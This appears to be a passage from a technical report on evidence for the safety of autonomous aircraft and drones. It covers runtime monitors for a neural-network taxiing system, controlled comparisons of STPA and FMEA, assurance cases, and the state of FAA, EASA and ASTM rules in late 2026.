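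Contract proof comes closest to a single approach used on two cases. Collins Aerospace used the AADL language and the AGREE tool for both the AHMIIAS copilot and the taxiing aircraft. The copilot's proof depends on the pilot answering in time, while the taxiing proof depends mainly on good position estimates. The two projects are good evidence that engineers can apply the method to both kinds of system, but not that it adds equal assurance to each.

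STPA has also been used in more than one case. Kopeikin extended it to teams, and *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) describes its first use on a neural network controller under runtime assurance. That controller and the taxiing aircraft are in the bottom row because both rely on software to correct the network.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

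The nearest precedent for testing assurance tools on several kinds of machine is a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the program's first phase, in which teams worked for 18 months and tried their tools on a taxiing aircraft, an off-road military vehicle and an undersea vehicle.

Boeing's taxiing system used a neural network to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline from camera images, and steered by that estimate. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) looked for failures before operation. They described runway scenes in Scenic, a language for generating random scenarios, and ran them in the X-Plane flight simulator using VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for conditions in which a system breaks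 its requirements. In some scenes the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. The researchers sorted the failures into kinds, confirmed their causes with further tests, and retrained the network. Retraining eliminated several kinds of failure and improved the steering overall, which is evidence that the method improved the system and that engineers could use it.

Collins Aerospace added protection during operation. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes monitors that estimate the distance from the centreline without using the network. The preferred monitor uses GPS. If GPS is unavailable or less accurate, the system uses a conventional vision algorithm that looks for the painted line, and if neither is available, it uses inertial sensors. Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data.

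The system then lets the aircraft continue, slows it or halts it, depending on how far it is likely to drift. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Both effects help the aircraft avoid needless stops, which are themselves a hazard on a runway.

To test the monitors, Collins trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, first without the monitors and then with them. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. They also intervened when a network trained only on afternoon images ran at noon. The first test comes close to measuring assurance efficacy, because it used the same faulty network with and without the monitors. But Cofer does not report the number of runs or the rate of missed or needless stops, so the size of the risk reduction is unknown. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based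 Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) presents the work only as a demonstration of how several technologies could be used.

In trials on a small aircraft, the system detected an obstacle and steered around it, and stopped when something obscured the camera. DARPA gives no figures for these outcomes either. The trials show that the protection can work outside a simulator, but not how often it would fail.

The other two vehicles provide weaker evidence about assurance. HRL Laboratories used mathematical analysis to predict when the off-road vehicle's software would behave unsafely, then confirmed the predictions in simulation. DARPA also reports better performance than a baseline system but doesn't identify the baseline. The undersea vehicle completed its mission with less time and energy, which is a gain in capability rather than safety. Each vehicle had its own teams and tools, so nobody could separate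 the effect of a tool from the difficulty of the vehicle.

Boeing has continued to work on automated taxiing. *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* (Warwick) describes demonstrations in a joint project with EASA to establish what regulators should require of safety-related AI. After taxi tests in 2025, Boeing was analysing whether the technologies had worked as designed (Boeing, 2025). A good result would support the taxiing system but would not show which assurance method was responsible.

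### Evidence of use and evidence of gain

On 24 April 2025, NASA held a closing review in Washington of its project on assuring autonomous systems. *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, Morris and Brat's (2025) abstract for the review, says that traditional systems have an established, if expensive, route to certification, but that it isn't clear whether one exists for autonomous or AI-enabled systems. Their project proposed careful changes to existing standards such as ARP4761A and ARP4754B, and developed tools to support them.

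Brat told the review that NASA's Ames Research Center had created or updated more than ten tools, which together covered every stage of development. His summary of their impact lists the organisations involved with each tool, such as Lockheed, Bosch and CERN for the requirements tool FRET, and Boeing for several others.

This is good evidence that engineers find the tools worth trying, but not that their systems became safer or that the engineers had better grounds for confidence in them. Many of the tools are free, and a company might use one because it saves time or makes a regulator's review easier. The table separates kinds of evidence that reports of success often mix.

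| Evidence | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers used the tool | The organisations on Brat's list | The tool is practical |
| The tool helped find faults | The errors in the AHMIIAS copilot | It can find some real faults |
| It found faults that another method missed | Model checking and testing on the K9 rover's software | It adds something to that method, for similar faults |
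| The system behaved better with it than without it | The monitors on the taxiing aircraft | It reduces the risk from that fault |

### Controlled comparisons of hazard analysis

Researchers have compared STPA with two older methods in more detail than they have compared most assurance techniques. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts start with each part of a system and work out how it could fail and what would happen if it did. In *fault tree analysis*, they start with an accident or hazard and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it.

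*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared all three methods at the University of Stuttgart. Twenty-one students were randomly divided into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system: train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, or an aircraft's collision warning system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then up to two hours to write safety requirements for the software. The groups worked in separate rooms and didn't know the researchers' hypotheses.

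| Average result | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA's lead in the share of requirements was statistically significant, with a *p* of 0.021 against FMEA and 0.001 against fault tree analysis. But the STPA groups worked significantly longer. STPA scored about 36% higher than FMEA in total but only about 10% higher per minute. The STPA groups used nearly all the time available, so they might have found more with extra time, but so might the FMEA groups if they had kept working.

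The score appears to measure how much of the combined list of requirements each method produced, not how many of the system's dangers it found. The three averages add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers counted a requirement again each time another method produced it. If they had counted each distinct requirement once, any overlap would have pushed the total above 100%. The score also doesn't penalize useless requirements, and the researchers seeded no faults that could have shown what every group missed.

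These scores come from 21 students working in groups, who produced nine reports, three for each method and only one for each combination of method and system. The experiment came close to varying the level of automation, since anti-lock brakes act by themselves while the collision warning system advises a pilot. But with one report per combination, an evaluator can't tell whether a change in STPA's advantage between systems is real or reflects differences between the groups.

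*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found a much smaller difference. In a case study of a car's collision avoidance system, FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA identified 22. The two lists contained 30 distinct hazards. FMEA missed 11 that STPA found, and STPA missed eight that FMEA found. If each of those 19 hazards were equally likely to appear on either list, a split at least this uneven would occur about 65% of the time.

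These counts depend on how finely analysts divide a hazard. The researchers' diagram shows nine hazards unique to STPA instead of 11, because two of STPA's broader hazards each matched two of FMEA's. They judged the overall results similar, although STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors. Neither method identified a hazard caused by human error, possibly because the system involved little human input.

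*STPA Primer*, an introduction to the method, claims that STPA finds all the causes that other techniques find and more. That claim is about causes rather than hazards, but it is hard to reconcile with eight missed hazards. A comparison of hazard analysis methods for digital control systems, sponsored by the power industry's research institute EPRI, was more cautious. According to a summary from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, it found that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several.

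The strongest support for STPA within aviation comes from regulators. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which about 20 specialists from the FAA, EASA, NASA and other bodies learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. The participants then compared their findings with in-service problems that neither they nor the original analysts had known about. They reported finding real flaws that the original teams had overlooked. On every survey question, more than two-thirds of respondents agreed.

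Keeping the later problems secret was a good precaution, because an accident seems easy to predict once you have read about it. The survey answers are still expert judgement rather than a count of faults. Thomas and Van Houdt caution that the exercises were limited in scope and that a successful STPA team typically needs an experienced facilitator. Participants suggested that a system built mostly to development assurance level C, with level A monitors and a thorough STPA review, might be safer than one in which every critical part meets level A by current standards. An evaluator could test this idea directly.

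### How a comparison can mislead

Readers can often tell when researchers are testing their own method by comparing the names on the study with those on the tool or its handbook. Someone who helped pilot the Stuttgart experiment was developing software for STPA. Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and Van Houdt was one of the FAA project's sponsors. Sulaman and colleagues had no obvious stake in the result and found the smallest difference. Three studies are too few to show that these ties affected the findings, but the ties are a reason to want independent replication.

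A baseline is usually easy to beat because the older method was given less time or less experienced analysts, but the choice of systems can have the same effect. The FAA project used systems with flaws discovered in service, so the standard assessments had missed something in each one. STPA could not do worse than them on those flaws. The project would have been fairer to the older methods if it had also checked whether STPA missed dangers that they had caught. A third group could have repeated the standard assessment with the same number of hours, since a second look by any method may find something new.

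Two pieces of evidence may seem to confirm each other when they share an assumption. A simulator, dataset or list of hazards used for both is a sign of a shared assumption. Fremont and colleagues ran their tests in the X-Plane flight simulator, so an error in how it draws shadows could affect both the failures they found and the improvement they measured after retraining. A drive on a real taxiway might reveal the error.

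Evaluators can also mistake a result about a model for a result about the whole system. *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a poster by NASA student interns Lin and Logsdon, warns against automatically extending evidence from one to the other. Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's position correctly in 99% of images. If the errors are scattered, the steering may smooth them out. If they all occur consecutively when the sun is low, the estimate will be wrong for 36 seconds in an hour, during which an aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second travels 360 metres. Evaluators can also wrongly conclude that a system is unsafe because its network is bad, when a good monitor may stop the aircraft before the network causes harm. A sign of confusing the model with the system is a safety claim that rests on a measure such as accuracy, with no test of the complete system.

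### Combining unlike evidence

An assurance case lets engineers use proofs, simulations, flight data and expert judgement together without converting them into one score. They divide the main claim into smaller claims and support each with a suitable kind of evidence. For the taxiing aircraft, the main claim might be that a bad estimate from the network won't take the aircraft off the taxiway. It could depend on these claims:

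- The engineers have identified the important hazards, according to a hazard analysis.
- The software always selects the right monitor and command, according to a proof.
- The monitors detect a drift in time, according to simulations.
- The brakes stop the aircraft within the predicted distance, according to tests on the aircraft.

All four claims have to hold, so an excellent proof of the second can't compensate for weak evidence that the brakes work. Collins built this kind of argument with Resolute, a tool that links the claims to the system's AADL model. Cofer shows the result exported to AdvoCATE, NASA's tool for writing and maintaining assurance cases.

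Engineers can record doubts in the case as *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim may be false or why the evidence may not support it. For example, low sun could blind both the network's camera and the vision monitor. The engineers could answer this defeater by showing that the GPS monitor takes over. But a new defeater is that tall buildings may block GPS near a terminal, leaving only the inertial monitor.

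Inertial position estimates get worse with time. If the sensor has a constant error of b metres per second squared, the position error after t seconds is ½bt². With a sensor error of 0.02 m/s², the estimate is off by one metre after 10 seconds and nine metres after 30. The engineers might therefore accept the inertial monitor for 10 seconds and require the aircraft to stop after that. If they couldn't answer the defeater, they would leave it open, and the authority could decide whether to accept the remaining doubt or restrict where the aircraft may taxi.

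While a conventional assurance case describes the system at the time of approval, a *dynamic* case also uses data from operation. Brat reports that NASA extended AdvoCATE to support dynamic cases and continued to develop a dashboard for it. His example of an AdvoCATE case links each hazard to its initial risk, the measures that control it, the residual risk and the argument behind them. One hazard is an encounter with a light aircraft. The drone controls this hazard by detecting and avoiding other traffic or by ending the flight.

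To update such a case, engineers need to connect its assumptions to things they can measure. Suppose the taxiing case assumes that the monitors will intervene no more than once in 1,000 hours, but they intervene four times in the first 500. If the assumption were correct, the chance of at least four interventions would be about 0.2%. The operator could limit taxiing to good light while engineers looked for the cause. They would then revise the expected rate, recalculate the residual risk and review every claim that depended on it. The weakness of this approach is that it tests only the assumptions someone chose to measure.

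### The US defence guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) offers practices for gathering the evidence. It is mainly for independent government test teams and covers the whole life of a system, from early models to tests after the military has accepted it. The table applies one practice from each stage to the taxiing aircraft.

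| Stage | Practice | Use on the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Development strategy | Code isolation | Separate the monitors from the network so that a change to the network can't alter them |
| Test strategy | Adversarial testing | Have another team try to mislead the aircraft with glare, false markings or bad GPS signals |
| Test planning | STPA | Look for commands that are unsafe in context, such as halting on an active runway |
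| Test execution | Cognitive instrumentation | Record the network's estimates and the monitors' choices so that testers can see why the aircraft stopped |
| Data analysis | Task-based certification | Approve straight taxiways in daylight before junctions or night operations |

The guidebook also recommends assurance cases, formal verification and runtime assurance, so a test team could gather several kinds of evidence about one system. It matches its methods to the problems of testing autonomy, such as incomplete requirements and software whose workings testers can't inspect. This helps a team choose a method but doesn't measure how much assurance the method adds.

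Two limits affect the guidebook's use across the three cases. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its models and measures for human-autonomy teams are not yet comprehensive or mature. The guidebook also excludes both decision aids that don't act physically and automated tasks in systems that people operate. An evaluator could use it for a drone that chooses a landing site and flies there by itself, but would need other guidance for one that only recommends the site to a pilot. Unless both tests used the same measures, a difference between the results could come from the guidance rather than the level of automation.

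## Where the evidence ends for autonomy not yet flown

Most of the evidence behind today's assurance comes from machines that have a person able to step in. A pilot can take over from an autopilot, and a rover's operators can change the next day's plan. Less of this evidence applies to a new system as people have less opportunity to intervene, so an evaluator needs to know which systems already fly and who supervises them.

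### What flies in late 2026

Automation supervised by a pilot is routine. Airliners use autopilots, automatic throttles and flight management systems, which store a route and guide the aircraft along it. A panel from the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions found that these systems had contributed significantly to commercial aviation's safety record (*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, 2013). Systems that take control from a pilot, such as Autoland and Auto GCAS, do so only in an emergency.

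Drones also fly regularly *beyond visual line of sight*, too far away for the operator to see them. Aerospace America reports that the FAA's BEYOND programme had recorded more than 70,000 drone flights by May 2025, many of them beyond line of sight. Even if none of those flights had hurt anyone, they would show with 95% confidence only that a drone hurts someone less often than about once in 23,000 flights. American operators still need case-by-case exemptions for such flights because the general rule that would replace those exemptions is not final.

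Most of the more ambitious examples are demonstrations:

| What flew or ran | When | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner autopilots and flight management systems | Every day | Routine, with pilots |
| Drones in the FAA's BEYOND programme | More than 70,000 flights by May 2025 | Regular, within a government programme |
| University drones flying in groups through wildfire smoke | Throughout 2025 | Demonstration |
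| Archer's Midnight air taxi under "supervised autonomy" | August 2025 | Demonstration |
| Skydweller's solar aircraft, on autonomous flights lasting several days | July to September 2025 | Demonstration |
| An AI adviser for cockpit decisions, from Kairós Aeroespacial | September 2026 | Finalist in an EASA competition |

The examples in Aerospace America don't fully support its description of 2025 as the year autonomy moved from experiment to operational capability. In a demonstration, the team chooses the weather, route and day, and can cancel if something looks wrong. Ryan reports that even with the cockpit adviser, the pilot still makes the decision. However, pilotless passenger flight isn't purely hypothetical, since China's aviation authority certified the design of EHang's two-seat EH216-S in 2023.

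### When no pilot can recover

Pilots sometimes save a flight from a fault that no designer anticipated. According to figures cited by Neogi and colleagues, equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. For over 45% of those malfunctions, the crew had no checklist or defined procedure and had to work out a response themselves.

These percentages fit the 2013 study's sample of only 20 major incidents, since 11 of 20 is 55% and five of 11 is just over 45%. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group chose events that involved managing the flight path, had happened since a 1996 FAA report, and had a final report by July 2009, rather than sampling at random. Even if those 11 cases had been a random sample, the true share without a procedure could be anywhere from about 17% to 77%, with 95% confidence. The group warns that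 its percentages don't show how often anything happens in ordinary flying.

The incidents also can't show how often pilots succeed. Many of the flights that crews failed to save would be among the 26 accidents that the group reviewed separately, and investigators may never hear about a rescue that goes smoothly. The group's other sources have gaps too. In 734 voluntary reports, crews described what they intended, but they wrote from memory and chose which events to report. Accident investigators are more thorough, but they usually can't reconstruct a crew's decisions with much confidence, and the people involved often aren't available to explain them. Because trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights recorded both good and bad decisions, their records are the most promising kind of data on recovery, although serious malfunctions are rare on such flights.

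An invented example shows why malfunctions without a procedure matter. Suppose 100 serious malfunctions occur, 45 of them without a procedure, and pilots recover from 95% of each kind. They lose five flights. A machine that recovers from 99% of the malfunctions with a procedure, but only half of the others, loses about 23, even though it fails a fifth as often as pilots when there is a procedure. To match the pilots overall, it would have to recover from about 90% of the malfunctions without one. An evaluator who took all the test faults from existing checklists would conclude that the machine was much safer than the pilots.

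A pilot on board may not be able to recover the aircraft when automation fails. Every electric air taxi now proposed has indirect flight controls, in which software interprets the pilot's commands before anything moves. Neogi and colleagues warn that pilots may be unable to fly some precise manoeuvres, such as landing on a rooftop in a crosswind, without new displays and automation. If that automation fails during the landing, the pilot may have the authority to take over but no practical way to fly the aircraft. Evidence that airline pilots recover from autopilot failures is of little use in this case.

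The American rule on cockpit equipment for large aircraft requires the equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Neogi and colleagues point out that such rules assume the aircraft is a tool used by pilots, who are responsible for flying it safely. An aircraft with no crew can't meet the purpose of a rule about crew intervention, so someone has to decide what should replace it.

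### One operator supervising many aircraft

When one person supervises several aircraft, the evidence about response times is the first to stop applying. A pilot who answers a warning within ten seconds in a simulator trial could take much longer while dealing with another aircraft. Neogi and colleagues expect an operator supervising several aircraft to work differently from both a pilot and an airline dispatcher, which creates different safety concerns.

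How long an aircraft waits for help depends on whether the aircraft get into difficulty separately or together. In an invented delivery service, each drone needs help once in ten hours, for an average of three minutes. If there are N drones and they need help independently, the chance that the operator is already busy when one of them asks is roughly

(N − 1) × 0.1 per hour × 0.05 hours

With two drones, this is 0.5%. With 20 drones, it is about 9%, which might be acceptable if a drone can hover safely while it waits.

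But if a sudden storm or a GPS failure affects all 20 drones at once, the last one waits 57 minutes for help. If each has 20 minutes of charge left, the operator can finish helping only six. In events like this, the drones have to handle the emergency without the operator, so the developer needs the same evidence as for a fully automatic design, even if the certificate describes the drones as "supervised".

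Like a storm, an error in shared data can affect many aircraft at once. The PARC/CAST group found that aviation was relying more on digital navigation and terrain databases, while problems with producing and distributing them persisted. If a radio mast is missing from one airliner's database, the error affects one crew, who may notice it, but the same error in a drone fleet's database could send every aircraft toward the mast on the same morning.

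An evaluator can test this by increasing the number of aircraft until the operator starts to miss things, planting some faults one at a time and others in every aircraft at once. The test should also include handovers between operators, since neither may take responsibility for the first few minutes of a fault that begins just before a shift ends. Average response time would be a poor measure, because it could be excellent over a month of separate faults even if most of the fleet had no help one afternoon.

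### Learned components in unfamiliar conditions

An engineer can prove things about a neural network, but only for inputs that someone can describe mathematically. Here is a tiny invented network that steers a taxiing aircraft using two measurements, x₁ and x₂:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
- y = 2h₁ − h₂

A negative y steers the aircraft toward the edge of the taxiway, and the safety rule is that y must never fall below −0.15. The engineers want the rule to hold whenever x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. The simplest analysis carries these ranges through the network, which puts h₁ between 0.1 and 0.5 and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. So y can't be lower than 2 × 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.2, but this bound is too low to prove the rule.

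The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no single input produces both. If the engineers halve each input range and analyse the four combinations separately, the lowest bound rises to −0.1, which proves the rule. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing could not do.

The method gets harder as the network grows. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, so practical tools have to use methods that need less computation. The main limit, even with better tools, is that nobody can write "every view of a wet taxiway at dusk" as a set of pixel ranges. Engineers can prove that a small change in brightness won't alter the steering much, but the real view may differ from the training images in a way the engineers never described.

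Statistical tests have a similar limit. If engineers test a network on n independent images, the probability that its true error rate exceeds the measured rate by more than

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

is at most δ. With 10,000 images and δ = 5%, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. A network that gets 1% of those images wrong therefore has a true error rate below about 2.2%, with 95% confidence. But this holds only if the aircraft will meet the same mix of conditions. If a tenth of its flights are in fog, where the network is wrong half the time, the overall error rate is 5.9%. EASA (2024) supported research on these problems, including how well data represent real conditions and what anyone can guarantee about performance on new data. In April 2025, NASA completed a major phase of a project that produced an open collection of video, lidar and position data for training air taxis to recognise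 birds, towers and people on the ground. Such a collection can make the training data more representative, but it can't show that they are complete.

Runtime monitors can help when conditions change. One kind measures how much an image differs from the training images and alerts the system if the difference is too large. In a hypothetical case, one image in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 1% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 images, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 999, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. The aircraft would repeatedly slow down or stop for no reason unless the designers required several alarms in a row. The 95% rate would also come from tests on unfamiliar conditions the testers had thought of, such as fog or snow, and the rate for conditions nobody thought of could be much lower.

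Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger, because a network may steer well past a new type of aircraft but fail on an ordinary-looking taxiway with worn paint. A monitor that checks the aircraft's position by independent means, as Collins's taxiing monitors did, therefore gives stronger protection than one that checks only the images.

JPL's two Mars drives in December 2025, 456 metres in all, used a learned component, but engineers simulated and corrected the routes first, so the drives don't give an error rate for the model alone. AIAA stresses that machine learning isn't the only way to build an autonomous system and that its benefits need weighing against the difficulty of verifying and maintaining it. Where a conventional algorithm would do the job, choosing it may add more assurance than any analysis of a network.

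### Systems that set their own subgoals

AIAA defines an autonomous aerospace system as one that achieves goals "within delegated and bounded authority" with little or no human intervention. Perseverance's planner fits this definition well, because operators choose the activities and the planner schedules them. A more autonomous system might receive only a broad goal and work out the steps itself.

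A search drone with the goal of finding a missing hiker might decide to follow a stream, land on a ridge to save its battery, or hover high above the valley to relay a phone signal. Each activity could be safe by itself, but the hovering drone might be in the path of the rescue helicopter. If engineers had written the list of possible activities, they could have checked each one for conflicts with other aircraft, but they have no list to check when the drone creates the activities itself.

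Evidence from planners is weaker for a drone that can create its own goals and new kinds of action. Model checking explores every state that a fixed set of actions can reach, so it could miss states that new kinds of action make reachable. A plan validator can check that the drone's steps lead to its goal, but not whether the goal was sensible. Even billions of tests on known goals wouldn't cover goals that the drone creates in response to an unfamiliar place.

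An evaluator can at least estimate how often something new will appear, using the Good–Turing method from statistics. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If the drone has set 2,000 subgoals in trials, and 40 kinds appeared only once, the chance that its next subgoal is of a new kind is about 2%. A flight with 25 independent subgoals would then have about a 40% chance of including at least one of a new kind. The estimate doesn't show whether the new subgoals are dangerous. It also stops applying if the drone moves from forests to a city, when an operator would most want it.

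Limiting the drone's authority is the most practical answer. A monitor can enforce a minimum height, a maximum speed and a safe distance from other aircraft, whatever subgoal the drone is pursuing. Its designers could also restrict it to approved kinds of subgoal, which would again give engineers a list to check. Stricter limits make more of the existing evidence applicable, but they also make the drone more like an ordinary planner and less able to handle the unexpected situations that open-ended autonomy was meant for.

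### What authorities accept

Regulators have started with systems that still have a person nearby. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act, aiming to keep aviation as safe as it is now. Ryan explains that this proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, and that a second proposal will set out the requirements for each domain. EASA discusses systems with a remote or absent user only in the new draft of its concept paper, which it calls a "vector of exploration".

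The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes *learned* systems, which stay fixed after training, from *learning* systems, which keep changing in service. Test results for a learned system remain valid until someone updates the system, but those for a learning system may be out of date the next day. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, so following it doesn't get an aircraft certified.

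SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body, are jointly writing a standard for machine learning, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. Their joint committee dates from 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft that August. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* later gave a target of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to complete a separate analysis by mid-2027 of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, so agreed methods for controllers that learned by trial and error will probably take longer.

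Small drones have a different route from DO-178C, which relies on tracing every piece of software to a requirement. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software Used in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), or F3201-26, relies mainly on testing, along with consistent development processes and careful version control. The developer chooses the tests, which may include random simulations, tests with the real hardware, or flights. ASTM wrote down practices that had already led to approvals by some authorities.

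The justification for asking for less evidence is that a drone has nobody on board. If a drone crashes once in 10,000 hours, and one crash in 100 kills someone on the ground, it causes one death in a million hours. The same software on an aircraft with passengers might cause a death in nearly every crash. This is a good reason when the drone flies over farmland, but a weaker one over a crowd, where far more than one crash in 100 might kill someone. Testing without detailed requirements also has the weakness described for trained machines, since it can show that the software works in the tested situations without showing which situations are missing.

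ASTM intends F3201-26 partly as a way to comply with Part 108, the proposed US rule for drone flights beyond line of sight. Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal to issue the final rule. As the deadline approached, the rule was still under review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which checks federal rules before publication, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026) reports that a senior transport official said the final version would be very close to the published proposal. He also said the department had taken extra time to avoid tying the rule to technology that might soon be out of date.

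| Document | Latest status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| EASA proposal on AI trustworthiness | Published November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA's replies still pending in September | Ryan |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | Draft of June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | EASA |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft in late October, with publication due by 31 December | EUROCAE |
| ASTM F3201-26 | Active since August | ASTM International |
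| Part 108 | Proposed on 7 August 2025; not final in early December 2026, with a deadline of 7 December | AVweb |

### Full autonomy or the best division of work

Specialists disagree about whether full autonomy should be the goal. Boeing and NASA's *2022 Autonomy Verification & Validation Workshop* (2022), which describes a project to plan assurance research up to 2045, presents the commercial case. In its account, many new air services will start with people in control, but the industry expects them to become more autonomous to stay economically viable. People would then monitor aircraft instead of controlling them.

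The saving from removing operators depends on how many drones each one already supervises. If an operator costs $60 an hour and each drone makes four deliveries an hour, one operator per drone adds $15 to every delivery, and one operator for 20 drones adds 75 cents. Removing that last operator would save only 75 cents per delivery, and the developer would lose whatever protection the operator still gave. In this example, cost is a much stronger argument for having one person supervise many drones than for having nobody supervise them. The calculation would be different for an air taxi, because a pilot also takes up a seat.

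Safety is also a reason to remove people. A machine can react faster than a person, and it doesn't lose consciousness in a tight turn. It can also work where radio signals take too long to arrive for remote control. A fully automatic design avoids requiring a surprised pilot to take over from a machine, which went badly on Air France Flight 447.

Neogi and colleagues take the opposite view on air taxis. They expect that, for the foreseeable future, these aircraft will depend on people to handle unforeseen problems, because researchers know too little about how people solve them to build the same ability into a machine. They also object to dividing tasks according to what people and machines each do better, since a person's ability depends partly on the design. Designers should therefore ask whether giving a task to the machine leaves the person able to recover when something else fails.

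The available data make removing people look safer than it is, because investigators record the accidents people cause much more reliably than the ones they prevent. Suppose people cause three accidents in a million flights and prevent ten. Accident reports would show only the three, and removing the people would seem to prevent all of them. But a machine that caused no accidents of its own would have to prevent more than seven of the ten that people prevented to do better than they did.

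But the record of human recovery may also overstate how well future pilots will recover. The incidents the PARC/CAST group reviewed happened before mid-2009, to crews who had often learned to fly with less automation. The group expected future pilots to have strong computer skills but, in some cases, less flying experience, and thought they would still need to know how to fly by hand. If automation does most of the flying, people may lose the skill they were kept for. A design that relies on human recovery therefore needs regular evidence that its operators can still recover from failures. The choice between full autonomy and shared work should depend on the function, and for many functions nobody has yet collected the data needed to make that choice.

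### Gathering the missing evidence in stages

Staged deployment means starting where a failure would do little harm, collecting data, and expanding if the results are good. A delivery service might begin over farmland in daylight, then fly at night, and only later over a town. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions an AI-based traffic detection system that EASA's AI programme manager thought might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. Some hazards appear only in real operation, so a sensible plan includes such assessment.

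In the least risky stage, the new system runs without controlling the aircraft. It records what it would have done while a pilot flies, and engineers compare its decisions with the pilot's. This can expose many bad decisions at almost no risk. But the aircraft always follows the pilot, so the comparison can't show how the system would have handled the consequences of its own decisions.

In the next stage, the machine flies and a person can intervene, so a safe record is evidence about the two together. Suppose a drone completes 10,000 flights without an accident, and supervisors intervene 20 times. If none of the interventions was needed to prevent a crash, the machine's accident rate without a supervisor is below about one in 3,300 flights, with 95% confidence. If all of them were needed, it would have crashed about once in 500 flights. The interventions are therefore the most useful part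 of the evidence, and a developer who reports only the number of accidents leaves them out. Engineers can narrow the range by replaying each intervention in a simulator to see what the machine would have done next.

Results from one stage also carry over only partly to the next. Flights over farmland reveal little about reflections from glass towers or gusts between them. Some dangers grow faster than the fleet. Ten drones in the same area form 45 pairs that could collide, while 100 form 4,950. As in conservative Bayesian inference, a good record justifies only limited expansion.

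People who gain nothing from the service may bear much of the risk while evidence is still being gathered. The Part 108 proposal could have this effect. Crewed aircraft can currently expect drones to give way, but Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, explains that the proposal would give drones the presumptive right of way, with four main exceptions. A drone would still have to yield if the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position electronically, is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or is in the controlled airspace around busier airports. It would also have to yield over the most densely populated areas.

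The pilot of an old light aircraft without a transmitter would therefore have to avoid a drone that is hard to see. A pilot flying at 100 knots who first notices a hovering drone 400 metres ahead has less than eight seconds to avoid it. The pilot could buy a transmitter, but would then pay part of the cost of making drone deliveries safe and may never order one. According to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (2026), more than half of the original comments on the proposal concerned right of way, and the FAA reopened comments on the subject until 11 February 2026. AVweb adds that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

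Companies have reasons to move through the stages quickly. At the event FedScoop covered, the head of the delivery company Zipline said that investors need certainty about the rules. That request is fair, but it is a separate issue from whether a stage has produced enough evidence. The operator and the authority can keep the two issues separate by agreeing, before a stage begins, how many flights it needs, which interventions and near misses will count, and what result would stop the expansion. Someone other than the operator should review the data, because the operator makes money if the expansion continues. People under the flight path can't easily opt out, so they also have a claim to see the results before the drones move from the farmland to the town.
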